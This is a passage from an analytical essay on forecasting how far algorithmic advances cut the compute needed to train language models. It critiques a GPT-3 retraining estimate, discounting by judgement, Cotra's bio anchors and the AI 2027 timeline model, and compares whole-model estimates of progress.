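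The reported gains for the recipe, mixture-of-experts, allocation and data multiply to between 216 and 441 before discounts, but the medians implied by the forecaster's discounted intervals multiply to only 50. Including unpublished methods brings the total back above 200, although that factor has the least evidence.

Three of the listed medians do not match their intervals. For example, an 80% interval of 1.5 to 13 gives a lognormal median of √(1.5 × 13), or 4.4, instead of 3.5. Replacing draws below 1 can't explain the difference, since it leaves these medians unchanged. The right-hand column below was recalculated from the stated intervals using the forecaster's rules, with the factors treated as independent.

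| Result | As reported | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Median reduction in compute | 170 | about 215 |
| Median reduction in hardware | 414 | about 520 |
| Chance that the hardware reduction exceeds 1,000 | 27% | about 32% |

The correction raises the totals by about a quarter, but the yearly rate for compute rises only from 3.6 to 3.8. The correction is also small compared with the forecast's uncertainty. The recalculated 80% interval for compute runs from about 40 to 1,200, and unpublished methods contribute 38% of the variance on the log scale. If every pair of factors had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would widen to roughly 18 to 2,500.

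### Recipe: the penalty may have been too small

Gundlach and colleagues later ran the closest controlled test of the recipe and measured a combined advantage of 1.33 or 2.7, depending on the method. The forecast had given a 12% chance to a multiplier of 1.33 or less. GPT-3 also had less to gain than the "retro" Transformer in that test, because OpenAI had already partly adopted two of the four changes, normalizing signals before each layer and using a cosine learning-rate schedule.

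Extending their two fitted curves to GPT-3's budget raises the 1.33 to about 3.1, but this extrapolates over more than eight orders of magnitude. Dwarkesh Podcast measured recipe gains of 1.24-fold a year on benchmarks at up to 10^19 FLOP, which would compound to 2.4 over four years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar figure, by guesswork, with less than 1.5 for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested and perhaps another factor of 2 for tricks they left out. A median closer to 2 than to 2.7 now looks reasonable, so the penalty was probably somewhat too small.

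### Mixture-of-experts: a penalty in the wrong direction

The forecaster reduced the mixture-of-experts gain because it might shrink with scale, but later scaling studies found that it grows. If retraining took 170 times less compute, the new run would need about 2×10^21 FLOP. At that scale, the trend that Tian and colleagues fitted gives a multiplier of about 6 for their sparsest recommended design. The forecaster had given a multiplier that high only a 2% chance.

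But that design uses about 3% of its experts at a time, and Tian and colleagues found that this share affects the gain more than any other design choice. GPT-4 reportedly used 2 of its 16 experts, or 12.5%. DeepSeekMoE, an open model from 2024, used 2.8 billion parameters per token and performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion, a gain of about 2.5. So the forecaster's median was a good estimate for designs of the time, even though the reason for the discount seems to have been wrong. The median was too low for designs that appeared soon afterwards.

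Tuning could explain part of the disagreement with the older comparisons that Gundlach and colleagues used to get their factor of 2. At large budgets, mixture-of-experts models do best with much larger batches than dense models do, because each expert learns from only a fraction of the tokens in a batch. An experimenter who copied a dense model's settings would therefore understate the gain from switching to mixture-of-experts.

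A shortage of text would not limit the gain here, though it could at frontier scale. Tian and colleagues' allocation formula gives roughly 140 billion tokens for a run of this size, less than half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

### Allocation: a formula that needed correcting

Allocation is the only factor that didn't require extrapolating from small models to GPT-3's scale, because the forecaster could put GPT-3's actual size and amount of training text into a published formula. But the formula turned out to be unreliable. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* tried to reproduce Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, obtained different constants, and warned that many results based on the original constants may need revision.

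The forecast is one of those results. Epoch AI's refitted law is approximately

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Repeating the calculation for GPT-3 with this law gives an optimal model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. Training it would take 1.9×10^23 FLOP, so the multiplier falls from 3.0 to 1.6. That is barely inside the forecaster's interval of 1.5 to 4.5, and it would cut the total saving by almost half. This factor had seemed the most certain of the six, and the forecaster applied no penalty to its central value.

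### Data: a discount that has held up fairly well

The best evidence on data comes from runs close to the relevant scale. Li and colleagues (2024), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, tested web datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Most historical datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, though the researchers claimed a factor of 10 for their own new dataset. The forecaster's median of 2.4 fits the older datasets well, but the upper end of 6 may be too low for the gains that better filtering could soon achieve.

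Dwarkesh Podcast's data gains of 1.51-fold a year would compound to 5.2-fold over four years, though they may be smaller in larger models. The same experiments also give reason to doubt one of the forecaster's two original results, a threefold gain over the Pile, which may partly reflect a weak baseline. The Pile did much worse than OpenWebText, a 2019 collection, probably because the Pile's patents, legal opinions and scientific papers help little with general questions in English. OpenAI also did not train GPT-3 on the Pile.

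A LessWrong comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, argues for large gains without distillation or synthetic data. It compares families of models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and reports a multiplier above 10 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. The comparison can't separate the effects of data, recipe and allocation. The forecast's medians for those three factors multiply to 20, which is consistent with a combined gain above 10.

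### Unpublished methods and hardware use

No public evidence establishes the factor for unpublished methods. The *gpt-oss model card* describes OpenAI's two open-weight models from 2025 as mixture-of-experts Transformers that build on the GPT-2 and GPT-3 architectures. The smaller one uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters for each token. Their design makes a radically different secret architecture less likely, but OpenAI could easily have left its best methods out of a public release, and we can infer little about training data or optimization from an architecture.

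Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that leading AI companies regularly find efficiency improvements, often by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. Three improvements of 1.2 and one of 2 would multiply to about 3.5, which matches the forecaster's listed median. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that Amodei's figures may also include better use of hardware and better data, which this forecast counts as separate factors.

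The original clues are similarly ambiguous. OpenAI's lead over open models in 2023 could have come from mixture-of-experts, better data or training after the main run, as the forecaster partly acknowledged. A lower price could reflect a model that is cheaper to run but no cheaper to train. If the unpublished factor were 1.5, the bottom of its interval, the recalculated total would fall from about 215 to about 75.

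The hardware factor is easier to defend because it has an upper limit. A chip that reaches 19.6% of its theoretical speed can become at most 5.1 times as fast at the same numerical precision. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides nanochat's 600-fold cost reduction since GPT-2 into guessed factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning methods, 8 for data and 2.5 for running the chips better. The 2.5 happens to equal the forecaster's median. Lower-precision arithmetic could add more. The forecaster cited a report of 60% faster training with 8-bit numbers, but the fastest attention code did not yet support them.

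Multiplying the factors for the recipe, mixture-of-experts and allocation shows roughly how much the later evidence matters. The forecast's medians multiply to about 20. The lowest later figures (1.33, 2 and 1.6) multiply to about 4, and the highest (3.1, 6 and 3.0) to about 56. The forecast is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, partly because the errors in the separate factors offset one another.

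### Was most of the progress a better-posed problem?

The commenter who proposed searching for the run that reaches a target loss with the least compute also objected to the idea of steady algorithmic progress. The commenter argued that nobody was solving that optimization problem before Chinchilla. Developers had limited text, stopped training too early, and lacked the means or patience for larger runs. On this view, much of the apparent progress came from developers becoming more willing and able to run larger experiments, and little came from better learning methods. The commenter expected few further gains from algorithms once developers had solved the problem properly, but thought better data could still help, since models with only 50 million parameters can play chess or Go as well as strong human players when trained on suitable games.

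The objection applies most directly to allocation, because OpenAI could correct GPT-3's ratio of text to parameters only once. That gain belongs in a comparison with GPT-3 but not in a projection of future progress. The forecaster made the same point but still leaned towards expecting future gains to accelerate. Dividing the reported total gain of 170 times by allocation's factor of 3 leaves 57 times, and lowers the annual gain from 3.6 times to 2.7 times.

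It is a less convincing explanation of everything else. The commenter accepted the sixfold recipe gain since GPT-3 but knew of no suitable measurement for mixture-of-experts. Tian and colleagues later came close to providing one. They worked out the best balance between model size and amount of training text separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models, and still found a large gain. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM is another example, but a less certain one because the LSTM may not have been well tuned. Large algorithmic gains can therefore still appear in a well-posed comparison, but there may be only a few of them.

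## Discounting by judgement: the risks and the alternatives

The GPT-3 forecaster appealed to base rates when cutting the recipe's measured gain of 6 to a median of 2.7. The forecaster had no list of earlier methods from which to calculate a base rate, so the size of the cut was a judgement.

Discounting published gains by judgement is reasonable because they often shrink when other people test them, as the twofold speedups claimed for new optimizers did, and because hardly anyone can afford to test them directly at frontier scale.

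A forecaster has to choose some discount, even if it is zero. Leaving the measured gain unchanged assumes that the old and new methods have the same scaling exponent. Similarly, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that a student who ignores AI when deciding whether to go to law school, because forecasts of it are speculative, is in effect assuming that human-level AI is far away.

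### Discounting only downward

Cautious forecasters usually choose a lower number, which is a mistake for gains that grow with scale. Suppose someone in 2017 had measured the Transformer's 7.9-fold advantage over the LSTM in tiny models and halved it to be safe. They would have forecast a gain of about 4-fold, whereas the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues give 77-fold at that year's compute budgets. Even if 77 is several times too high, halving moved the forecast in the wrong direction. The GPT-3 forecaster made the same mistake by cutting the mixture-of-experts gain.

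Energy forecasters have made similar errors. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, many cost projections remain too pessimistic, especially for fast-improving technologies such as solar panels and batteries, and this can steer investment towards worse options. A low estimate of efficiency gains is cautious for a developer budgeting for a training run, but not for a regulator who wants to know how soon a dangerous capability will become cheap.

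An adjustment can allow for an estimate being too low as well as too high. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model includes a transfer factor from computer vision, which the group's staff estimated in an internal poll. The factor has a median below 1 but a 20% chance of exceeding 1.

### Counting one doubt twice

A forecaster double-counts a doubt by lowering each multiplier because small experiments exaggerate gains, then halving the total for the same reason. This is easy to do when the two steps are far apart or when different people take them. For example, the GPT-3 forecaster estimated each gain with the earlier methods in place, so the total of 170 already allows for overlap. A reader who halved it to 85 because the methods probably overlap would be correcting for overlap a second time.

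One contributor to AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) avoided this mistake. He considered predicting a later date for automated coding because AI systems' poor reasoning habits and imperfect alignment might delay it. But those problems had already slowed the trend he was extrapolating, so they justified a later date only if they were going to slow progress more than they had before.

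### Familiar numbers and shared biases

The GPT-3 forecaster wondered whether unfounded conservatism explained why all six listed medians were between 2.2 and 3.5. A multiplier of 2 or 3 sounds reasonable for almost any method, so it is easy to settle on. Measured gains vary more, from under 1.05 for a learning-rate schedule to about 7 for a mixture-of-experts design.

Pulling every estimate towards a familiar value does little harm to their product if some estimates rise and others fall. It does much more harm if the familiar value is too low, because the errors compound. If five factors are each 20% too low, their product is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, times the true value. If the errors were the same size on the log scale but independent in direction, the product would typically be off by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 3. Checking the factors one at a time is unlikely to reveal the problem,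 since uneven tuning alone can cause a 20% error.

### Why a wide interval is not enough

Widening an interval expresses more uncertainty but doesn't correct a misplaced centre. The GPT-3 forecast, for example, gave mixture-of-experts only a 2% chance of reaching the multiplier of 6 that later work implies for a sparse design. Doubling the standard deviation on the log scale would have raised that chance to 15%, but left the median, and its contribution to the median of the total, at 2.5. It would also have raised the chance that mixture-of-experts wastes compute from 1.5% to 14%, with little evidence to support the increase.

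Epoch AI's newsletter estimates software progress as a whole by judgement. Its best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and its author warns that he might give different numbers on another day. That is admirably frank, but anyone who plans around a single figure still depends on the 10. Over three years, a factor of 10 a year gives a thousandfold gain, while a factor of 3 gives a 27-fold gain.

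Intervals are also usually too narrow. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968. The forecasters were on average 53% confident of being right, and were right 23% of the time. The New York Fed found that professional forecasters' stated uncertainty roughly matched their errors up to a year ahead, but not beyond that. Intervals may therefore be unreliable for extrapolations over many orders of magnitude of compute.

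Other studies compared people's intervals with the outcomes:

| Study | Who gave the intervals | Intended coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* | 93 experts | 75% | 46% |
| The same study | 1,459 non-experts | 75% | 12% |
| *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* | Study participants, not described as experts | 90% | 30–35% |

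The experts did much better than the non-experts, but still missed more than half of the outcomes. *Health Opportunity Costs*, which asked clinicians and health-policy experts to estimate uncertain quantities, used 80% intervals because these typically show less overconfidence.

The COVID-19 result gives a rough idea of how much to widen an interval. If the errors are normal and the centres are right, a 75% interval that contains the truth 46% of the time needs to be 1.9 times as wide. Widening the GPT-3 forecaster's recipe interval by that factor on the log scale changes it from 1.25 to 6 into 0.6 to 12. None of these studies tested forecasts of efficiency multipliers, so 1.9 is only a guide. The centres may also be wrong. In the Fermian study, most misses came from estimates that were too high, and lowering those estimates would have helped more than widening the intervals in both directions.

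### Cotra's adjustment to algorithmic progress

In her 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra applied a discount based on judgement, which others have since examined closely. She started from OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.68-fold a year, and lengthened the halving time. She argued that researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody had trained a transformative AI system, so progress towards one would have to come indirectly. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control.

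Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the opposite direction. She had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts her rate at 30% a year, against 200% in later estimates from Epoch AI. It also reports that total effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. It concludes that the error in one parameter, her 30% rate, was enough to make the whole forecast wrong when combined with smaller errors in the same direction.

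The discount caused only part of the error. The estimated yearly gain was a factor of 1.3 with the discount and 1.68 without it, while the later data gave 3. Over ten years, these compound to factors of about 14, 180 and 59,000. On a log scale, removing the discount closes about 31% of the gap between 1.3 and 3. The rest of the error came from the starting evidence. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the measured rate of progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. Cotra worried that a narrow benchmark would exaggerate progress, but the AlexNet benchmark understated it.

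The figure of 3 is uncertain, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of it reflects larger compute budgets. It also describes progress in language models, which may differ from progress towards the system Cotra had in mind. The final date may also have influenced the inputs. If a median around 2050 seemed respectable in 2020, a higher estimate of algorithmic progress might have led to a compensating change elsewhere in the model.

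How much such an adjustment matters depends on the other inputs. Hadshar put forecasts from a tournament into Cotra's model and then applied a rough version of her adjustment to them. The adjustment made no significant difference to the results.

Replacing old judgements can also bring in new ones. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) revised Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model. Using newer trends in compute and algorithms moved the predicted date of full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure he found hard to support with data. That estimate alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, a larger shift than the newer trends produced.

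### The dispute over AI 2027

The forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic, which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*, contains many parameters set by judgement. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) argues that some of them largely determined the result. One was the assumption, in the faster-growth version of the model, that each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters gave the 10% figure no uncertainty and hardly explained it.

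That parameter is very powerful. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later doublings together fit into

4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the task length becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

titotal also criticized a sensitivity test. The forecasters had assumed that scores on a research benchmark would level off at 2.0, and reported that limits between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. But the model only needed a score of 1.5, so every limit they tried was high enough to reach it. With a limit of 1.4, it would never have done so. Moreover, the simulation did not use the date from this fitted curve. Each forecaster entered a date by judgement, which Lifland said the curve had informed.

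AI Futures Project rejected most of the critique but paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Fixing one error in the code moved the median forecast by nine months. All the corrections together, including some from another critic, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's parameters, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The group defended accelerating growth, and now thinks it deserved more than its original 45% weight. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

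*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to how closely each side thinks a model should match past data. But a close match isn't enough to determine a forecast. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to the same data almost equally well, and one predicted an infinite task length by 2030 while the other predicted a task length of a few months. Forecasters have to use judgement to choose between such curves, so the forecast should include uncertainty about that choice. titotal was right that fixing a parameter at 10% did not do this, and Lifland's later version gave the parameter a distribution. But following titotal's advice to make plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty still requires some idea of which outcomes are likely enough to plan for.

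The forecasters have continued to revise their judgements. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. It led him to cut the task length he thought necessary from three years to one.

Lifland's experience is the best evidence in this dispute for discounting by judgement. When the original model gave a median of December 2028, he moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In the AI Futures Project update of mid-2026, he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate than the model's original date. Corrections to the model had also moved its dates later. He still adds time for unknown mistakes, but less than before, because the newer model has had more testing.

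### Partial pooling towards a base rate

Partial pooling is a more disciplined way to discount. It takes a weighted average of a method's own measurement and the typical result for comparable methods, giving the measurement less weight the less reliable it is. For multipliers, it averages the logarithms.

Let m be the measured multiplier and σ the standard deviation of its error as a guide to the full-scale multiplier, including the error from extrapolation. Let b be the median full-scale multiplier of comparable methods, and τ the standard deviation of their true log multipliers. If both distributions are lognormal,

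w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

ln(pooled median) = w·ln m + (1 − w)·ln b

pooled standard deviation = √(w·σ²)

Suppose a small experiment gives a multiplier of 2.0 with an error of 0.4, and comparable methods have a median of 1.2 with a spread of 0.3. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has published a suitable base rate. The measurement gets a weight of 0.09/0.25, or 0.36:

0.36 × 0.693 + 0.64 × 0.182 = 0.366

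The pooled median is e^0.366, or 1.44. The pooled standard deviation is 0.24, which gives an 80% interval of 1.06 to 1.96.

Unlike a habitual cut, pooling can raise an estimate. With the same base rate and error, a measured multiplier of 1.0 becomes 1.12. The pooled estimate also stays closer to the measurement when the measurement error is smaller. If the error in the measured 2.0 were only 0.1, the pooled median would be 1.90.

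A real base rate would need a list of methods of the same kind that someone drew up before knowing how they performed at large scale, including those that failed. Each would need a full-scale comparison with a well-tuned baseline. The list should not be limited to methods with good small-scale results, because the base rate would then already reflect a good small-scale result and pooling would count that result twice. The spread also needs a correction, because errors in the full-scale comparisons make the methods look more different than they are. If their measured log multipliers have a standard deviation of 0.5 and each comparison has an error of 0.4, the true spread is √(0.25 − 0.16), or 0.3.

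Pooling fails for a method that doesn't belong with the others. It reduces the Transformer's 7.9 to 2.4 with the same inputs. But 7.9 is almost four standard deviations above the measurement this base rate predicts, so the forecaster should suspect that the comparison group is wrong.

If a method has results at several sizes, it is better to pool its trend with those of comparable methods. In the earlier three-size example, the slope was 0.062 with an error of 0.020, which gave a multiplier of 6.8 at 10^27 FLOP. If comparable methods had trends centred on zero with a spread of 0.05 (again an invented figure), pooling would lower the slope to 0.054 and the multiplier to about 5.5, but the gain would still grow with scale.

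Until better records exist, experts could rate a method's characteristics instead of guessing its discount. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes this approach for energy costs, which experts forecast poorly when asked directly. Researchers asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much customization they needed, then matched the ratings to measured rates of cost decline. For solar and wind technologies, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. For a training method, experts could rate how sensitive it is to tuning, or whether it relies on a resource that large runs lack. Someone would still have to measure how these characteristics relate to scaling trends.

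### Showing how much the judgement matters

A sensitivity table makes the effect of the chosen inputs visible. This one gives the pooled median for a measured multiplier of 2.0, with the base rate's spread held at 0.3:

| Base-rate median | Measurement error 0.2 | Error 0.4 | Error 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 1.2 | 1.71 | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.83 | 1.66 | 1.59 |

The differences look small for one method but compound across several. For five such methods with an error of 0.4, changing the base rate from 1.0 to 1.5 raises the median of the product from 3.5 to about 13. Pooling therefore doesn't remove a shared bias, but it puts the bias in one number that other people can challenge. The table should also include values that would change the decision, which the benchmark test in the AI 2027 model omitted.

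Forecasters should record each adjustment separately, with its size, the reason for it, and the evidence that would reverse it. Lifland could check the delay he had added earlier because he had reported both the model's date and his own. A written list also makes double counting easier to spot, since the same reason will appear twice.

Comparing separate estimates helps if they are independent. Kokotajlo became more confident in mid-2026 because extrapolations from task length, coding speedups and company revenue all gave him nearly the same date for automated coding. But he had chosen the parameters for all three. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing parameters.

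It would be better for several people to estimate the discount from different evidence and write down their answers before discussing them. If three estimates each have an error of 0.4 on the log scale, the error of their average is 0.23 if the errors are independent, but 0.33 if they have a correlation of 0.5.

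## Checking the result against estimates from whole models

A forecaster who has multiplied several discounted speedups together can check the total against the record of released models. If a 2025 model matches a 2023 model using a tenth of the training compute, the changes made in between multiplied efficiency by 10. The forecaster can calculate this without listing the methods or assuming how they overlap, but needs each model's release date, a measure of ability that works for old and new models alike, and each model's training compute, which many developers don't disclose.

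### The least compute for a fixed score

The simplest method is to choose a score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and fit a line through these models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does this for a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. The compute required fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average of the lines that Scher weighted by judgement. He forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

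Each line passes through only a few models, so one unusual pair can produce an absurd slope. One of Scher's lines fell 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI points out in its newsletter that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, which would compound to a 240-million-fold gain over a year. A more likely explanation is that xAI used more compute than it needed.

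Scher calls this *catch-up* progress because it measures how quickly developers learn to match an ability that somebody already has. Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to copy, so their methods may improve more slowly.

### Fitting a statistical model

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used all the models they could find, not just the record-holders. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with their losses on Wikipedia text and on an older test set called Penn Treebank, and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and tokens become more effective each year:

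L = A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and t the time in years. Parameters become more effective at rate g and tokens at rate h, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^(g+h) a year. They compared about 90 versions of the formula. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year.

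Ten years at that rate gives a factor of about 20,000, close to the 22,000 that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. But the 95% interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to ten-year factors from about 17 million down to 380.

Loss on old text says little about newer abilities, and a single benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. They then assumed

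capability = k·ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained at several sizes with one recipe. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly reduction in compute is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

This result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a fourfold reduction, while the Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold reduction. The reduction is larger when k is lower because a lower k means that compute contributed less to the observed improvement, and methods and data contributed more.

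*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures ability by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Epoch AI lists the paper's estimate as threefold a year. In the paper's model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

A newer analysis shows how much the estimate depends on the method. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, as a function of compute, release period and developer. They found that progress shared by all developers between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5, or by about 3.5 a year. But in the same data, the least compute a major developer needed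 to score 15% fell 50-fold. When they included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

The 7.5 is for a typical model, while the larger figures are for the most efficient one. Efficiency varies widely even within a company. After allowing for developer and date, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. With that much variation, releasing hundreds more models would keep producing new efficiency records even if the typical model never improved.

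| Source | Measure of ability | Yearly reduction in compute | Interval | Reduction over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss | 2.7 | 1.8 to 5.3 (95%) | 53 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Task length | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) | 81 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, typical model | 3.5 | not given | 150 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 (across Llama families) | 1,300 |
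| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) | 10,000 |
| MIRI | Judgement, from record-holders | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) | 160,000 |

The intervals understate the disagreement about method. Epoch AI reports a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64 for the 2024 study after an update to its data.

Some evidence suggests slower progress. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best scores that open-weight models reach at each level of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one group of models also described the next group well, which suggests little change in efficiency. On mathematics, the attainable score kept rising. However, each comparison extended only about three months ahead. Even if efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would improve by a factor of only 1.6 in that time, which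 would be easy to miss.

### When better methods and larger budgets go together

In the 2024 formula, all developers have equally good methods at a given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption can bias the estimated rate, because developers know how good their methods are when they choose their budgets.

If the companies with the best methods also train on the most text, their models do well for both reasons, but the formula attributes the whole improvement to the text. It then overstates the effect of scale and underestimates algorithmic progress. The bias can also go the other way. If a company with excellent methods leads the market with a modest training run while its rivals compensate with larger ones, the formula understates the effect of scale and overestimates algorithmic progress.

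Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, with a true rate of progress in data efficiency of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

He also found a hint that the real bias is upward. Controlled experiments give a scaling exponent for data of about 0.37, but the 2024 study's was about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so it could be nine times too high on a logarithmic scale. If the same correction applied to the whole 2.7-fold yearly reduction, progress would be only 12% a year.

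Whitfill presents this as a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. Even so, Anson Ho, who led both studies and wrote the Epoch AI newsletter, calls the objection potentially devastating. It applies less to his 2025 method, because models trained with the same recipe can't differ in the quality of their methods. But that method relies on just three model families from one company.

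Errors in the compute figures can also bias the result. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to scale, and report that compute there grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8×10^23 FLOP. GPT-4.5 would then have taken 4×10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If OpenAI used much less compute, the analysis overstates the contribution of scale.

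### Gains that small experiments leave out

Multiplying the efficiency gains found in small experiments usually gives a total gain measured by pretraining loss on fixed text. Totals estimated from benchmark scores include several other gains, so the two totals should differ even if both are correct.

For a distilled model, a dataset may record only the small model's own compute and leave out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their 2025 analysis, but researchers can remove only the models they know were distilled.

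Training after the main run has a similar effect, because developers rarely publish how much compute it takes. Developers can also train for whatever the benchmarks measure. When Mertens and colleagues switched from MMLU-Pro to a mathematics test, shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold.

Growth in compute also adds to the total efficiency gain, because some gains, such as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, increase with scale even without any new method.

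The whole-model studies can't easily separate this effect from new inventions. In 2024, Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the scaling exponents changed, which fitted almost as well as the one they chose. In 2025, they assumed that progress was the same at every scale because they had too little data to test the alternative.

### How much of the progress is better data?

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that people wrongly credit algorithms with gains that came from better training data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks measure. He also cites the billions of dollars that developers spend on expert-written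 examples.

Millidge suggested settling the question by training old and new recipes on both old and new data. Dwarkesh Podcast ran a similar experiment a year later at 10^19 FLOP and found a larger multiplier for data than for recipes, which supports Millidge's view at that scale.

The researchers on the podcast nevertheless expect limits to the kind of data progress they tested. Most of their datasets are different selections from the same web archive, and selecting more carefully can only help so much. They did not test text written by AI models or new material from human experts.

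In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach accepts that data matters but doubts that its quality explains most of the gain. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag with fewer than 30 billion tokens of educational web text, while OpenAI had used perhaps 100 billion. OpenAI could have got part of this three- or fourfold gain from a larger dataset of the same quality, because it had repeated a small dataset about ten times while Karpathy used fresh text. Karpathy also chose a better balance between text and model size.

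Gundlach estimates that data quality alone accounted for a factor of 2 to 4. Even that gain may be specific to HellaSwag, if educational web pages resemble its questions. Including every data-related gain raises his yearly rate from about 1.6 to 2.2. He finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialized benchmarks, such as those in advanced mathematics.

If a forecaster takes the "data" multiplier from a comparison like Karpathy's, that multiplier already includes some of the benefit of Chinchilla's allocation. Multiplying by a separate factor for allocation would count that part of the benefit twice.

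The historical totals based on loss don't settle how much of the gain came from data. In a forum discussion of *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a commenter noted that an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper explained all but a factor of 3 of the 22,000-fold gain, which seemed to leave little room for data. Fogelson, a coauthor of the paper, replied that their totals measure loss and don't explain improvements in ability more broadly. Better data could greatly improve benchmark scores while barely changing the loss on Wikipedia text.

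On current evidence, data probably accounts for most of the benchmark progress in small pretrained models. The evidence is weaker for improvements in loss, and nobody has run the experiment at frontier scale.

### Comparing the two totals

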